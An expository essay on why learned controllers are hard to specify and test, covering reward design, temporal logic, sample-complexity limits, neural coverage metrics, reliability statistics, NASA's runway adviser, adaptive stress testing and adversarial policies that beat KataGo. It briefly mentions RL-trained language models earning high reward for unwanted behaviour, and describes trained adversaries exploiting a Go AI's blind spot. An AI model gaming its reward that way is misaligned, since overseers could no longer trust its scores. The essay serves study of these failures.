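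Suppose a delivery drone picks its landing spot from camera images. Nobody can specify which images show a good spot, but we can require the drone to stay inside its permitted area and not descend too fast. Both rules are exact, and they can be checked with satellite positioning and an altimeter, without using the images.

These rules work because something other than the learned component measures the quantities in them. "Never land on a person" is just as short, but a monitor enforcing it would have to recognise people, which is again a task nobody can specify. The rules also cover only the hazards someone thought of, and a drone that never takes off would satisfy all of them because they don't require it to be useful.

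When a data set is the only description of a task, Goodloe's best hope is topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics that computes features of the data's shape and separates them from noise. A learned function ought to respect these features, so engineers could use them as specifications. Goodloe described this as basic research that would need time. Even if it succeeds, features computed from the data can't cover situations missing from it.

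### A reward function is not a specification

Goodloe's argument also applies to reinforcement learning, even though the designer always writes down an exact reward function. A reward function ranks policies by their expected total reward, but it does not separate acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour, as a specification does. The highest-ranked policy can therefore be unacceptable.

For example, suppose a gearbox controller receives a reward of 1000/t for reaching its target speed in t seconds and a penalty of 20 each time the engine over-revs. (The numbers are invented, and there is no discounting.) A ten-second run without over-revving scores 1000/10 = 100, while an eight-second run that over-revs once scores 1000/8 − 20 = 105. If these are the only options, a learner that works perfectly will find the optimal policy, which breaks the rule against over-revving.

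A penalty above 25 would fix this case. Suppose the designer sets it at 1,000. The learner avoids the certain violation, but another way of driving may also take eight seconds and over-rev in only 2% of runs. Its expected total is 125 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 105, still higher than the safe run's 100. To make the safe run better whenever the probability of over-revving exceeds q, the penalty must be at least 25/q. For a limit of 10^-5, that is 2.5 million, in a task where everything else is worth about 100. The learner would also have difficulty discovering this penalty, since at that probability the engine over-revs only once in 100,000 runs on average.

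Some rewards serve only to speed up learning, which makes rewards harder still to read as requirements. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) calls these "bread crumbs" and distinguishes them from rewards that define the task, but the learner adds both kinds together. The gearbox controller's small training rewards for speed are bread crumbs, since nobody requires the car to be fast at every moment.

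A proof that a learner maximises its reward therefore doesn't show that it obeys a rule, and in the gearbox example the proof would show that the learner breaks it. For the same reason, language models trained by reinforcement learning can earn high rewards for unwanted behaviour. One remedy is to keep the rule out of the reward and have the learner maximise reward only among policies that satisfy the rule. This excludes the eight-second run whatever its reward, but it requires a separate way to write the rule.

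### Requirements in temporal logic

Many researchers write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying programs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use in robotics. A formula combines propositions, statements that are true or false in each state, using "not" (¬), "and", "or" and operators about time: X (at the next step), F (eventually, meaning now or at some later step), G (always, from now on) and U (until).

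The rule that the engine never over-revs is

G ¬overrev

which requires "not over-revving" to be true at every step. A more complicated example is a controller that has to swing a pendulum up and balance it:

F G upright

G upright is true at a step if the pendulum is upright then and at every later step. F G upright requires that there be such a step, so the pendulum may fall over many times first, but from some point on it must stay up. G F upright is weaker, because the pendulum must always return to upright but may fall infinitely many times.

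These formulas differ in whether a finite recording of the system can prove or disprove them. A single over-rev disproves G ¬overrev, but no finite recording can prove it, since the engine might over-rev later. A recording can prove F goal ("eventually reach the goal") but can't disprove it, and it can neither prove nor disprove F G upright. Manganaris and colleagues combine such requirements in an example where an office robot must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once.

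A program can check a formula by translating it into an automaton, a small machine that reads the propositions true at each step. For the two offices, the automaton leaves its start when the robot reaches the first office and returns when the robot then reaches the second. The robot meets this part of the requirement if the automaton returns to its start infinitely often. Adding the automaton's position to the policy's state also gives the learner the memory it needs, just as a counter of decisions since the last shift does for the gearbox.

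A variant called signal temporal logic adds numbers and deadlines. An engineer can use it to require that engine speed stay at or below 6,000 RPM for the first 40 seconds. It also measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the formula. A run that peaks at 5,850 RPM has a margin of 150, and one that peaks at 6,100 has a margin of −100.

None of this removes Goodloe's problem, because every formula depends on a labelling function that determines which propositions are true in each state. For "over-revving", the function compares a number with 6,000. For "pedestrian ahead", it would have to be another classifier without a specification. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) extends temporal logic so that formulas can contain arithmetic conditions on the state, and engineers no longer have to encode each proposition by hand. This helps with large numerical state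 spaces, but engineers still have to know which condition to write.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Most learning algorithms need a reward, so a written requirement usually has to be translated into one. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that a suitable reward always exists, but Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on earlier history. They proved this for each of three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies, and as an ordering of trajectories, or sequences of states and actions.

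On a grid, the task "always move in the same direction" has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. Any policy that mixes directions is unacceptable. No reward that depends only on position and move can rank the four acceptable policies above all the others.

Suppose a robot passes two doorways in turn and must keep left at one and right at the other, in either order. Let a and b be the rewards for keeping left and right at the first doorway, and c and d the rewards for keeping left and right at the second, with any discount already included.

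| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | yes | a + d |
| Right, left | yes | b + c |
| Left, left | no | a + c |
| Right, right | no | b + d |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. Whatever the four numbers are, if both acceptable policies earn 10, the unacceptable ones earn 10 on average, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

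The result depends on what the state contains. If the state also records which side the robot took at the first doorway, a reward of 1 for taking the other side at the second solves the problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states that the limit applies to rewards that are Markov in the state space in which the task is defined. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) proves a similar result for robots whose next subtask should depend on the previous one, and solves the problem with a reward that takes the previous subtask as an input. Reward machines, which are automata that issue rewards, are a general way to add such memory. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends them to tasks that involve counting, which a fixed number of automaton states can't capture.

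Another solution is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some combination of signals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) accordingly treats Abel's result as a limit of one notation for goals. This reading seems right, because the doorway task is clear even though a single memoryless reward cannot express it.

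Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each state is visited under each acceptable policy and under each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then solves a set of linear inequalities that require the acceptable policies to earn more reward than the others. They tested the algorithm on random tasks in environments with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

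The algorithm needs a list of the acceptable policies and a complete model of the environment, and both are hard to supply. The gearbox has three actions in each of 1,705 states, which gives 3^1705 deterministic policies, or about 10^813. The choice of reward can also depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

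*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward correctly represents the temporal specification "eventually reach the goal" for all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. This is because discounting can favour a faster route over one that is more likely to reach the goal. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever, or a slow route that has a 1% chance of arriving at each step. The slow route is better because it eventually arrives with probability 1. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut is worth about 0.89 and the slow route only 0.50.

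A discount factor of 0.9999 corrects this, since the slow route is then worth 0.99 and the shortcut 0.90. But if the slow route's chance per step is one in a million, its value falls to 0.01 and the shortcut is again worth more. A large enough discount factor exists for any environment, but how large it must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

### Why infinite horizons defeat finite samples

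If the translation into rewards fails, a learner could try to satisfy the temporal formula directly. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee would then be useful. It would let engineers calculate in advance how many samples the learner needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The calculation may use ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not the unknown transition probabilities. Such guarantees exist for discounted rewards.

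Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm has this guarantee for all "never" requirements. Their counterexample is essentially a robot that must never fall into the water. It starts on platform A and can either stay there or move permanently to platform B. In one environment, A is perfectly safe and B has a one-in-a-million chance per step of tipping the robot into the water. In the other, the risks are swapped.

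Staying on A satisfies the requirement with probability 1 in the first environment but with probability 0 in the second, where even a tiny risk of falling, repeated forever, eventually leads to a fall. A change of 0.000001 in two transition probabilities therefore turns the best policy into the worst. Yet a learner that takes 1,000 samples has at least a 99.9% chance of seeing no fall, in which case it can't tell the environments apart. With more samples it could, but the same argument would then apply to a pair of environments with a smaller risk.

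Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, independently proved a more general theorem. A formula has an efficient PAC guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. G ¬overrev, F goal and F G upright all fail this test. In their counterexample, one action leads to the goal with probability p per attempt, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. Until the learner has seen one of these events, it can only guess which action is which. The number of samples it needs is at least

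N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives 230 samples when p = 1% and about 2.3 million when p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number chosen in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on such problems, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 in the first set, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

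The result changes if the requirement has a deadline. If the robot only has to stay dry for 1,000 steps, choosing the wrong platform lowers its probability of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the mistake doesn't matter with a tolerance ε of 1%. Real vehicles have finite service lives, so engineers can often replace "never" with "not within this many hours". However, a longer deadline requires more samples.

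The theorems also concern learning from samples, not proof about a known model. A model checker can verify G ¬overrev over an infinite run because the engineer has supplied the transition probabilities, including the zeros. No number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a sufficiently small one, but an engineer who knows that a mechanical interlock makes a transition impossible can set its probability to zero in the model.

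### Ways round the limit

Yang and colleagues list four ways to proceed. A designer can choose a goal with a deadline, or change the meaning of the temporal operators, for example by discounting them. An algorithm can report whatever accuracy it has achieved, although the reported ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Finally, the designer can assume more about the environment, such as a lower limit on all nonzero transition probabilities. If engineers know that every possible transition has at least a one in a thousand chance of occurring per step, they can calculate how many samples will probably reveal them all.

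*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) builds on that last option without requiring the limit to be known. In stage k, its algorithm guesses that the smallest nonzero transition probability is at least 1/2^k. It then takes enough samples that, if the guess is right, it finds a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. The guess eventually becomes right, at stage 20 if the true minimum is one in a million. Later, the tolerance becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, and from then on every successful stage returns an exactly optimal policy. The bounds on the failure probabilities, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

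After some stage, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. This guarantee is stronger than earlier results, such as a 2025 method by Majumdar and colleagues that can return suboptimal policies infinitely often. It is compatible with the impossibility theorems because that stage depends on the unknown probabilities. An engineer who stops the algorithm at stage 15 cannot tell from its output whether it has reached that stage.

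The result covers goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states". Other researchers have shown how to reduce all LTL formulas to goals of this form. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives a narrower result, with sample bounds for a learner that can try any action in any state, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, still treats choosing a reward that maximises the chance of satisfying an LTL formula as a crucial obstacle, and proposes a more flexible combination of rewards and discounts to overcome it.

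## How much of the state space tests can cover

Once engineers have a specification, they must decide which situations to test and when to stop. They usually use a coverage figure as a guide, but for a learned policy "90% coverage" could mean three things. Code coverage is the share of the program's structure that the tests have exercised. State coverage is the share of all possible situations that they have tried. Operational coverage is how well the tests represent the situations the system will meet in use. Tests can reach 100% code coverage while trying almost none of the possible states, and many of the states they do try may never occur in use.

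### Coverage of code

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself. It suits programs whose behaviour depends on decisions that a programmer wrote, but a typical neural network has hardly any such decisions. Each node adds up the previous layer's values, multiplied by weights, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The program is a loop containing one decision, which is whether the sum is negative. A single input usually exercises both outcomes, because some nodes have positive sums and others negative ones, so one test can satisfy MC/DC. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a network's flow of control doesn't represent what it learned in training.

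Researchers therefore began to count nodes instead of lines of code. The testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017:

neuron coverage = (nodes that at least one test drives above a threshold t) / (all nodes)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold, t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-node example in which the same activations produce 67% coverage with t = 0 and 17% with t = 0.75. High coverage can also be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100%. A node counts as covered after one activation, regardless of the other nodes' activations at the time.

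Sun and colleagues tried to restore the idea behind MC/DC. Under their main criterion, two tests cover a pair of nodes in neighbouring layers if the earlier node switches between active and inactive, every other node in its layer keeps its status, and the later node switches too. One of their own examples shows how the analogy can fail. The later node adds twice the value of node A and subtracts seven times the value of node B. (A third node stays at zero.)

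| | Node A | Node B | Sum at the later node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 × 0.4 − 7 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Test 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 × 0 − 7 × 2 = −14 |

Under the criterion, A counts as having switched the later node off, because A changes status and B does not (a sum of exactly zero counts as active). But the −14 comes entirely from B, whose value rose from 0 to 2. A node can stay active while its value changes, unlike a condition in MC/DC, which can only be true or false. Sun and colleagues add three criteria that also track values, which helps, but someone must decide how large a change has to be to count as significant.

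Researchers generated tests for ten networks that recognise handwritten digits. The tests covered between 87% and 100% of the node pairs under the main criterion. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning that the network gave different labels to two nearly identical images. Two networks had full coverage, and their adversarial shares were 9.4% and 12%. Coverage describes the tests and not the quality of the network, as it does for ordinary code, so these results don't discredit the measure by themselves. Its usefulness depends on whether tests with higher coverage find more faults.

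Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, two of which steer a car, using attack algorithms that they had modified to raise neuron coverage. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of faults found, and 33 showed a negative one. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. Coverage measures divide the possible inputs into cells, and testing one input per cell makes sense if inputs in the same cell behave alike. But adversarial examples lie throughout the cells, so inputs in the same cell can behave differently. Earlier studies that credited high coverage with finding faults therefore more likely found them because their test generation methods searched for adversarial examples directly.

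Newer measures also have problems. A leading one, from 2023, scores a set of tests by how widely the nodes' values vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a node the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the tests with values of ±10 come first and 62.5 if those with values of ±5 do. In experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

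*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. The measures were better at recognising varied test sets, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image and language models, but the explanation also applies to policies, because a gearbox controller also has to change its action somewhere between two similar states, and a cell may contain the place where it does so wrongly.

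A finer measure counts the on/off patterns of all the nodes together. The network computes a linear function as long as the pattern stays the same, but n nodes have up to 2^n patterns. The wheeled robot that Amir and colleagues verified had 32 hidden nodes and so up to 4.3 billion patterns, and a network with 200 hidden nodes has up to 10^60.

### Coverage of states

NASA's gearbox controller has 1,705 states, and a program can test them all in a fraction of a second. Adding sensors quickly makes this impossible. A robot with 40 sensor readings, each rounded to ten levels, has 10^40 states. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^23 years. A trillion tests would cover one state in 10^28.

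Ten levels is also coarse. Doubling the number of levels multiplies the number of states by 2^40, or about a trillion. Even then, a test at one level shows nothing about the values between levels unless the policy behaves regularly between them.

Many of the 10^40 combinations can't occur because, for instance, neighbouring distance sensors usually give similar readings. Counting the rest requires a model of the environment. Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few readings instead of all 40. The 40 readings form 780 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of levels, for 78,000 in total. Each test covers 780 of them, so as few as 100 tests might be enough, though in practice it takes more. These tests would expose any fault that depends on just two readings. If a fault needs five readings to be at particular levels, a random test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering it.

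Kim and colleagues describe a variant for networks with complicated inputs such as images. Another network compresses each input into a few features, and testers count their combinations. This makes the number of tests manageable, but the result depends on whether the features capture whatever makes the policy fail.

### Coverage of the states met in use

Testers can instead sample the situations they expect in use and leave the rest untested. If a system only labels pictures, they can collect the pictures once and reuse them after every change to the network. A policy is different because its actions partly determine which states come next.

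The can-collecting robot is a simple example, again with invented numbers. Searching on high charge leaves the battery low with probability 0.2. Searching on low charge flattens the battery with probability 0.3, in which case someone recharges it; otherwise the charge stays low. The robot spends about 17% of its steps on low charge if it always recharges in that state, and 40% if it always searches.

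Now suppose the robot's sensors work less well on low charge, so that it bumps into furniture in 3% of low-charge steps and 0.1% of high-charge steps. Testers who record the recharging robot will measure a bump rate of 0.58%. If retraining then produces the policy that always searches, the overall rate rises to 1.26%, even though the rate in each state is unchanged. Tests based on the old recordings would not show the increase, because those recordings contain the old mix of states.

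After retraining, testers have to run the new policy in a simulator or the real world to generate its test situations. The exceptions are systems whose actions don't affect the relevant part of the state, such as a program that recommends runways, which can't change the wind.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

In statistical testing, engineers run the system in realistic use, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail, without having to count states. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing this takes. They studied ordinary software, so the limit they found is not specific to systems that learn.

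They assume that the software fails on each input with the same small probability p, independently of earlier inputs. The probability of at least one failure in n inputs is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the system receives K inputs an hour, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt) after t hours. Life-critical aircraft systems have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure to around 10^-7 to 10^-9 per mission. For a limit of 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure has to be

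10 / (−ln(1 − 10^-9)) ≈ 10^10 hours

A test of such a system would therefore run for ten billion hours on average before the first failure. Testing several copies at once divides that time by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a precise one would take longer still.

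Engineers usually hope to see no failures at all, and a similar formula applies. If the true failure probability per mission is p, the system completes n missions without failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To reject every value of p above a limit p₀ with confidence 1 − δ, testers need (1 − p₀)^n to be at most δ, which gives

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p₀

For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so showing that the failure probability per mission is below p₀ takes about 3/p₀ missions without a failure. If p₀ is 10^-9 and each mission lasts ten hours, that means three billion missions, which would take 3.4 million years on one copy of the system or 342 years on 10,000 copies. One copy that flies continuously for a year without failing completes 876 missions, which shows with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 3/876, or 0.34% per mission.

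If a failure occurs, engineers repair the program and the count starts again, because the repaired program is a new one. Reliability growth models are meant to avoid this restart by extrapolating from the history of repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. According to the model, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required level, and the last of these would take 340,000 years to appear. The extrapolation also assumes that each repair leaves the rest of the program intact, which is doubtful for a network because retraining alters weights that many decisions share.

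Another idea is to run three separately written versions and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in 10^12. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often highly reliable versions fail together takes as long as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

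Testing is practical for less demanding reliability targets. Showing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 hours on average takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 copies running in parallel can complete in under two weeks. For the most demanding targets, developers of conventional software have to rely on other evidence, such as traceability and proofs. A learned policy often lacks that evidence, which leaves its developers relying on tests to show more than tests can.

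### Simulation and importance sampling

Testing in a simulator that runs faster than real time could shorten the process. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help real-time systems, since the program itself takes time to run and someone has to check every answer. But computing has become much cheaper since their 1993 paper. If 10,000 computers each simulated a small policy at 1,000 times real speed, they would complete ten billion hours of testing in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so the number of hours would no longer be the obstacle.

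However, this result is a failure rate for the simulated world. Suppose one real flight in ten million meets a form of icing that the simulator leaves out, and the policy always fails in it. The real failure probability is at least 10^-7 per flight, a hundred times the limit, however many failure-free hours the simulator has run. To rule out such omissions by observation alone, engineers would need about as many real flights as the simulation was meant to replace. They can argue from physics or engineering knowledge that the simulator leaves out nothing important, but this argument becomes part of the evidence and needs checking too.

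Importance sampling cuts the number of simulated runs. Testers make rare events more common than they really are, and then give each resulting failure less weight to compensate. If x describes the events in a run, p(x) is their real probability and q(x) is their probability in the test, the estimate from N runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail

Suppose a violent gust occurs in one flight in a million, and the policy fails in half of those flights. The true failure probability is 5 × 10^-7, so ordinary simulation produces one failure in two million runs on average. If the testers put the gust into one run in ten, they weight each failure by 10^-6/0.1 = 10^-5. In 1,000 runs they can expect about 100 gusts and 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 10^-5 / 1,000 = 5 × 10^-7, the true probability.

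The method assumes that the testers know how rare the gust is and have made every important cause of failure more common in the tests. If the policy also fails in one flight in 100,000 for a reason nobody thought of, the same 1,000 runs would miss it about 99% of the time, and the estimate would still be 5 × 10^-7, about 20 times too low.

Both methods also assume, as Butler and Finelli do, that the failure probability is constant. This is reasonable for a frozen policy in an unchanging environment, but not for an online learner, whose failure probability changes with its weights. Successive decisions within a mission aren't independent, so testers should count each mission, rather than each decision, as one test.

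### NASA's runway adviser

A NASA project shows how much the meaning of a test result depends on which situations are tested. Air traffic controllers decide which runways an airport uses and in which direction, mainly according to the wind, because aircraft should take off and land into it. *Runway Configuration Assistance*, by Memarzadeh and Kalyanam at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a tool that recommends a runway configuration to the controllers, who make the final decision.

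Nobody could let a learner experiment at a working airport, and an accurate simulator is hard to build, so the tool learned from records of controllers' decisions in 2018 and 2019. Ordinary Q-learning works badly on fixed records. It may overestimate the value of an action that the controllers rarely took, and it never gets to try the action and find out. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training error for each recorded state:

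log(sum of e^Q over all actions) − average Q of the actions the controllers took

Suppose a network values three configurations at 2.0 each, but the controllers always chose the first. The penalty is log(3e²) − 2 ≈ 1.10. If the values of the two unused configurations drop to 0, the penalty falls to 0.24. Training therefore lowers the values of actions that are rare in the records, unless the records support high values for them. At Denver, the resulting policy agreed with the controllers 47% of the time, compared with 5% for an ordinary deep Q-network trained on the same records.

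The reward counts traffic handled, taxiing times, aborted landings and changes of configuration. It doesn't include the official wind limits, so the tool could learn to respect them only indirectly, from the controllers' habits and from landings that went wrong. The limits are therefore worth checking separately.

*Formal Verification of a Machine Learning Tool for Runway Configuration Assistance* (Razzaghi, Memarzadeh and Kalyanam, 2025) reports a verification for the airports at Charlotte, Denver and Dallas–Fort Worth. The limits come from an FAA order. On a dry runway, for example, the crosswind may not exceed 25 knots and the tailwind may not exceed 10 knots.

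#### The temporal formulas

The researchers wrote the requirement in computation tree logic. Linear temporal logic describes a single run, while computation tree logic describes a tree of possible runs and adds two operators, E ("on at least one path") and A ("on every path"). Here a path is a sequence of winds over a day. With φ standing for "the recommended runways are within the wind limits", they chose two formulas:

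- EF φ: on at least one path, the tool complies at some point.
- EG φ: on at least one path, the tool complies all day.

Neither is a safety requirement. If the wind can develop in two ways every hour, a day has 2^24, or about 17 million, paths, and EG φ is true if the tool complies on just one of them. AG φ requires it to comply on all of them. Razzaghi and colleagues give EG its standard meaning when they introduce the logic but later explain it as "for each path", which is the meaning of AG. A model checker would return only true or false, and AG φ is false if any possible wind leads to a violation, whereas the published percentages are counts from simulations.

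The printed formula for the wind components also needs checking, because it adds the runway and wind angles where it should subtract one from the other. Whichever way one measures the wind's direction, the formula confuses headwinds and tailwinds on either the north–south or the east–west runways. This may be only a misprint, but it shows why someone has to validate a formal specification before relying on a check against it.

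#### What the percentages mean

According to the study's summary, 70% of recommendations met the criteria under worst-case winds and 94% under realistic ones, but the detailed results from Razzaghi and colleagues are more complicated.

| | Charlotte | Denver | Dallas–Fort Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds: "safe" recommendations | 100% | 70.5% | 84.5% |
| Random winds: crosswind limit broken | 4.7% | 16.7% | 6.2% |
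| Random winds: tailwind limit broken | 0% | 15% | 20.3% |
| Realistic winds: crosswind limit broken | 0.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Realistic winds: tailwind limit broken | 0% | 5.8% | 2.6% |

The 70% figure is for Denver, which had the lowest result of the three airports. The 94% also seems to come from Denver, where 5.8% of recommendations broke the tailwind limit. If so, it leaves out crosswind violations, and the share that met both limits was between 90.5% and 94.2%. "Safe" can't simply mean meeting both limits, because 20.3% of recommendations at Dallas–Fort Worth broke the tailwind limit, which would make at most 79.7% safe rather than the reported 84.5%.

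The "worst-case" winds were 100,000 random draws for each airport, with every direction and every speed up to 30 or 40 knots equally likely. The researchers didn't search for the winds that the tool handles worst. The 70% is therefore the share of possible winds in this range that the tool handles correctly, with a 40-knot wind counting as much as a 5-knot wind.

How many violations were avoidable depends on the airport's runway layout. Charlotte's main runways all run north–south. By simple geometry, about 4.3% of the random winds there would exceed the dry-runway crosswind limit of 25 knots, whichever way the runways are used. That is close to the 4.7% of violations in the table, so probably no recommendation could have avoided them. Denver has both north–south and east–west runways, and by the same calculation more than 99% of the random winds leave at least one direction within the limits.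 Nearly all of the violations there were therefore avoidable, although restricting traffic to one direction may have reduced the airport's capacity.

For the realistic test, the researchers used weather records from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how the wind changes from hour to hour, then simulated 100 days, 100 times each. The result estimates the share of recommendations that would comply in weather like that of those two years, which are also the years the tool learned from. If a recommendation complies with the tailwind limit 94.2% of the time and the hours are independent, the tool complies for a whole day only 0.942^24 ≈ 24% of the time. Winds persist, so violations probably cluster and the true share of compliant days is higher, but the difference can't be calculated from the hourly rate alone.

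A stronger check seems possible for this tool. Its recommendations don't affect the wind, so a day complies exactly when every hour does, and compliance is a single-decision property. Memarzadeh and Kalyanam describe the tool's state as the hour, eight wind directions, six ranges of wind speed and two kinds of visibility, which makes 24 × 8 × 6 × 2 = 2,304 states. A program could list the recommendation in every state and calculate the worst wind that the state allows. This would replace a percentage with a complete list of the states in which the tool can break a limit. A later version adds cloud, traffic and more detailed visibility, but it still has only 460,800 states.

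In *Responsible AI for Air Traffic Management*, Memarzadeh, Wang and colleagues later tested how input errors affect the tool. Random errors had to reach 0.14 on the scale of the network's inputs to reduce the tool's performance by 5%. Errors of 0.02 were enough when an algorithm used the network's weights to choose the most harmful ones.

### Searching for likely failures

Directed search applies the same idea to whole runs, using an algorithm to look for failures rather than waiting for them to occur by chance. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed such a method at NASA Ames and other institutions and used it on prototypes of ACAS X, which replaces airliners' existing collision avoidance system.

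Adaptive stress testing runs the system under test in a simulator and uses reinforcement learning to train a second learner to cause a failure. The learner controls disturbances such as the behaviour of other aircraft and sensor errors. For ACAS X, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* defines a failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

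A learner that only had to cause a collision would find absurd ones. A car coming the other way can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely failure. The probability of a sequence of independent disturbances is the product of their probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(run) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

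A reinforcement learner maximises the sum of its rewards, so its reward at each step can be log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the disturbance x. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), it also receives an infinite penalty if the run ends without a near miss. Suppose one failure requires a single disturbance with probability 10^-6, and another requires three with probability 0.1 each. Using natural logarithms, their total rewards are −13.8 and −6.9, so the learner is steered towards the second, which is a thousand times more likely.

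The learner only chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determine the disturbances, and a tree search tries out promising sequences of seeds. Testers can therefore use the method on large existing simulators without access to their internal workings or full state. A variant runs the new system and the old one side by side and searches for encounters in which only the new one fails. Lee and colleagues obtained prototypes from the FAA while ACAS X was in development and reported their findings to its designers.

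The method depends on the probabilities assigned to the disturbances, as importance sampling does. It also finds individual paths without adding up their probabilities. A system whose most likely failure has probability 10^-6 may have 10,000 other failures with probability 10^-8 each, whose combined probability is a hundred times higher. Like other testing, the search generally can't prove that no failures exist.

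### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go offers clear evidence that excellent average performance can hide serious failures. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and that opponent won more than 97% of its games.

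The adversary is a weak Go player. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves, until it found a way to make KataGo blunder. In the main attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group, because KataGo fails to detect the danger. Human experts can learn the attack and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

This is an extreme example of how a system's performance depends on the states it meets in use, since only the opponent had changed. KataGo seldom reached these positions in games against itself or ordinary strong players, so its record against those players did not reveal the weakness. The attack also worked, unmodified, on other superhuman Go programs. This is relevant to Butler and Finelli's objection to voting, because separately trained networks can evidently share a fault, just as separately written programs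 can.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against a known fault in Go AIs and found a way to beat each of them. Such a fault should be easy to repair in Go, because the rules are exact, the adversary can make only legal moves, and a human beginner can learn the defence.

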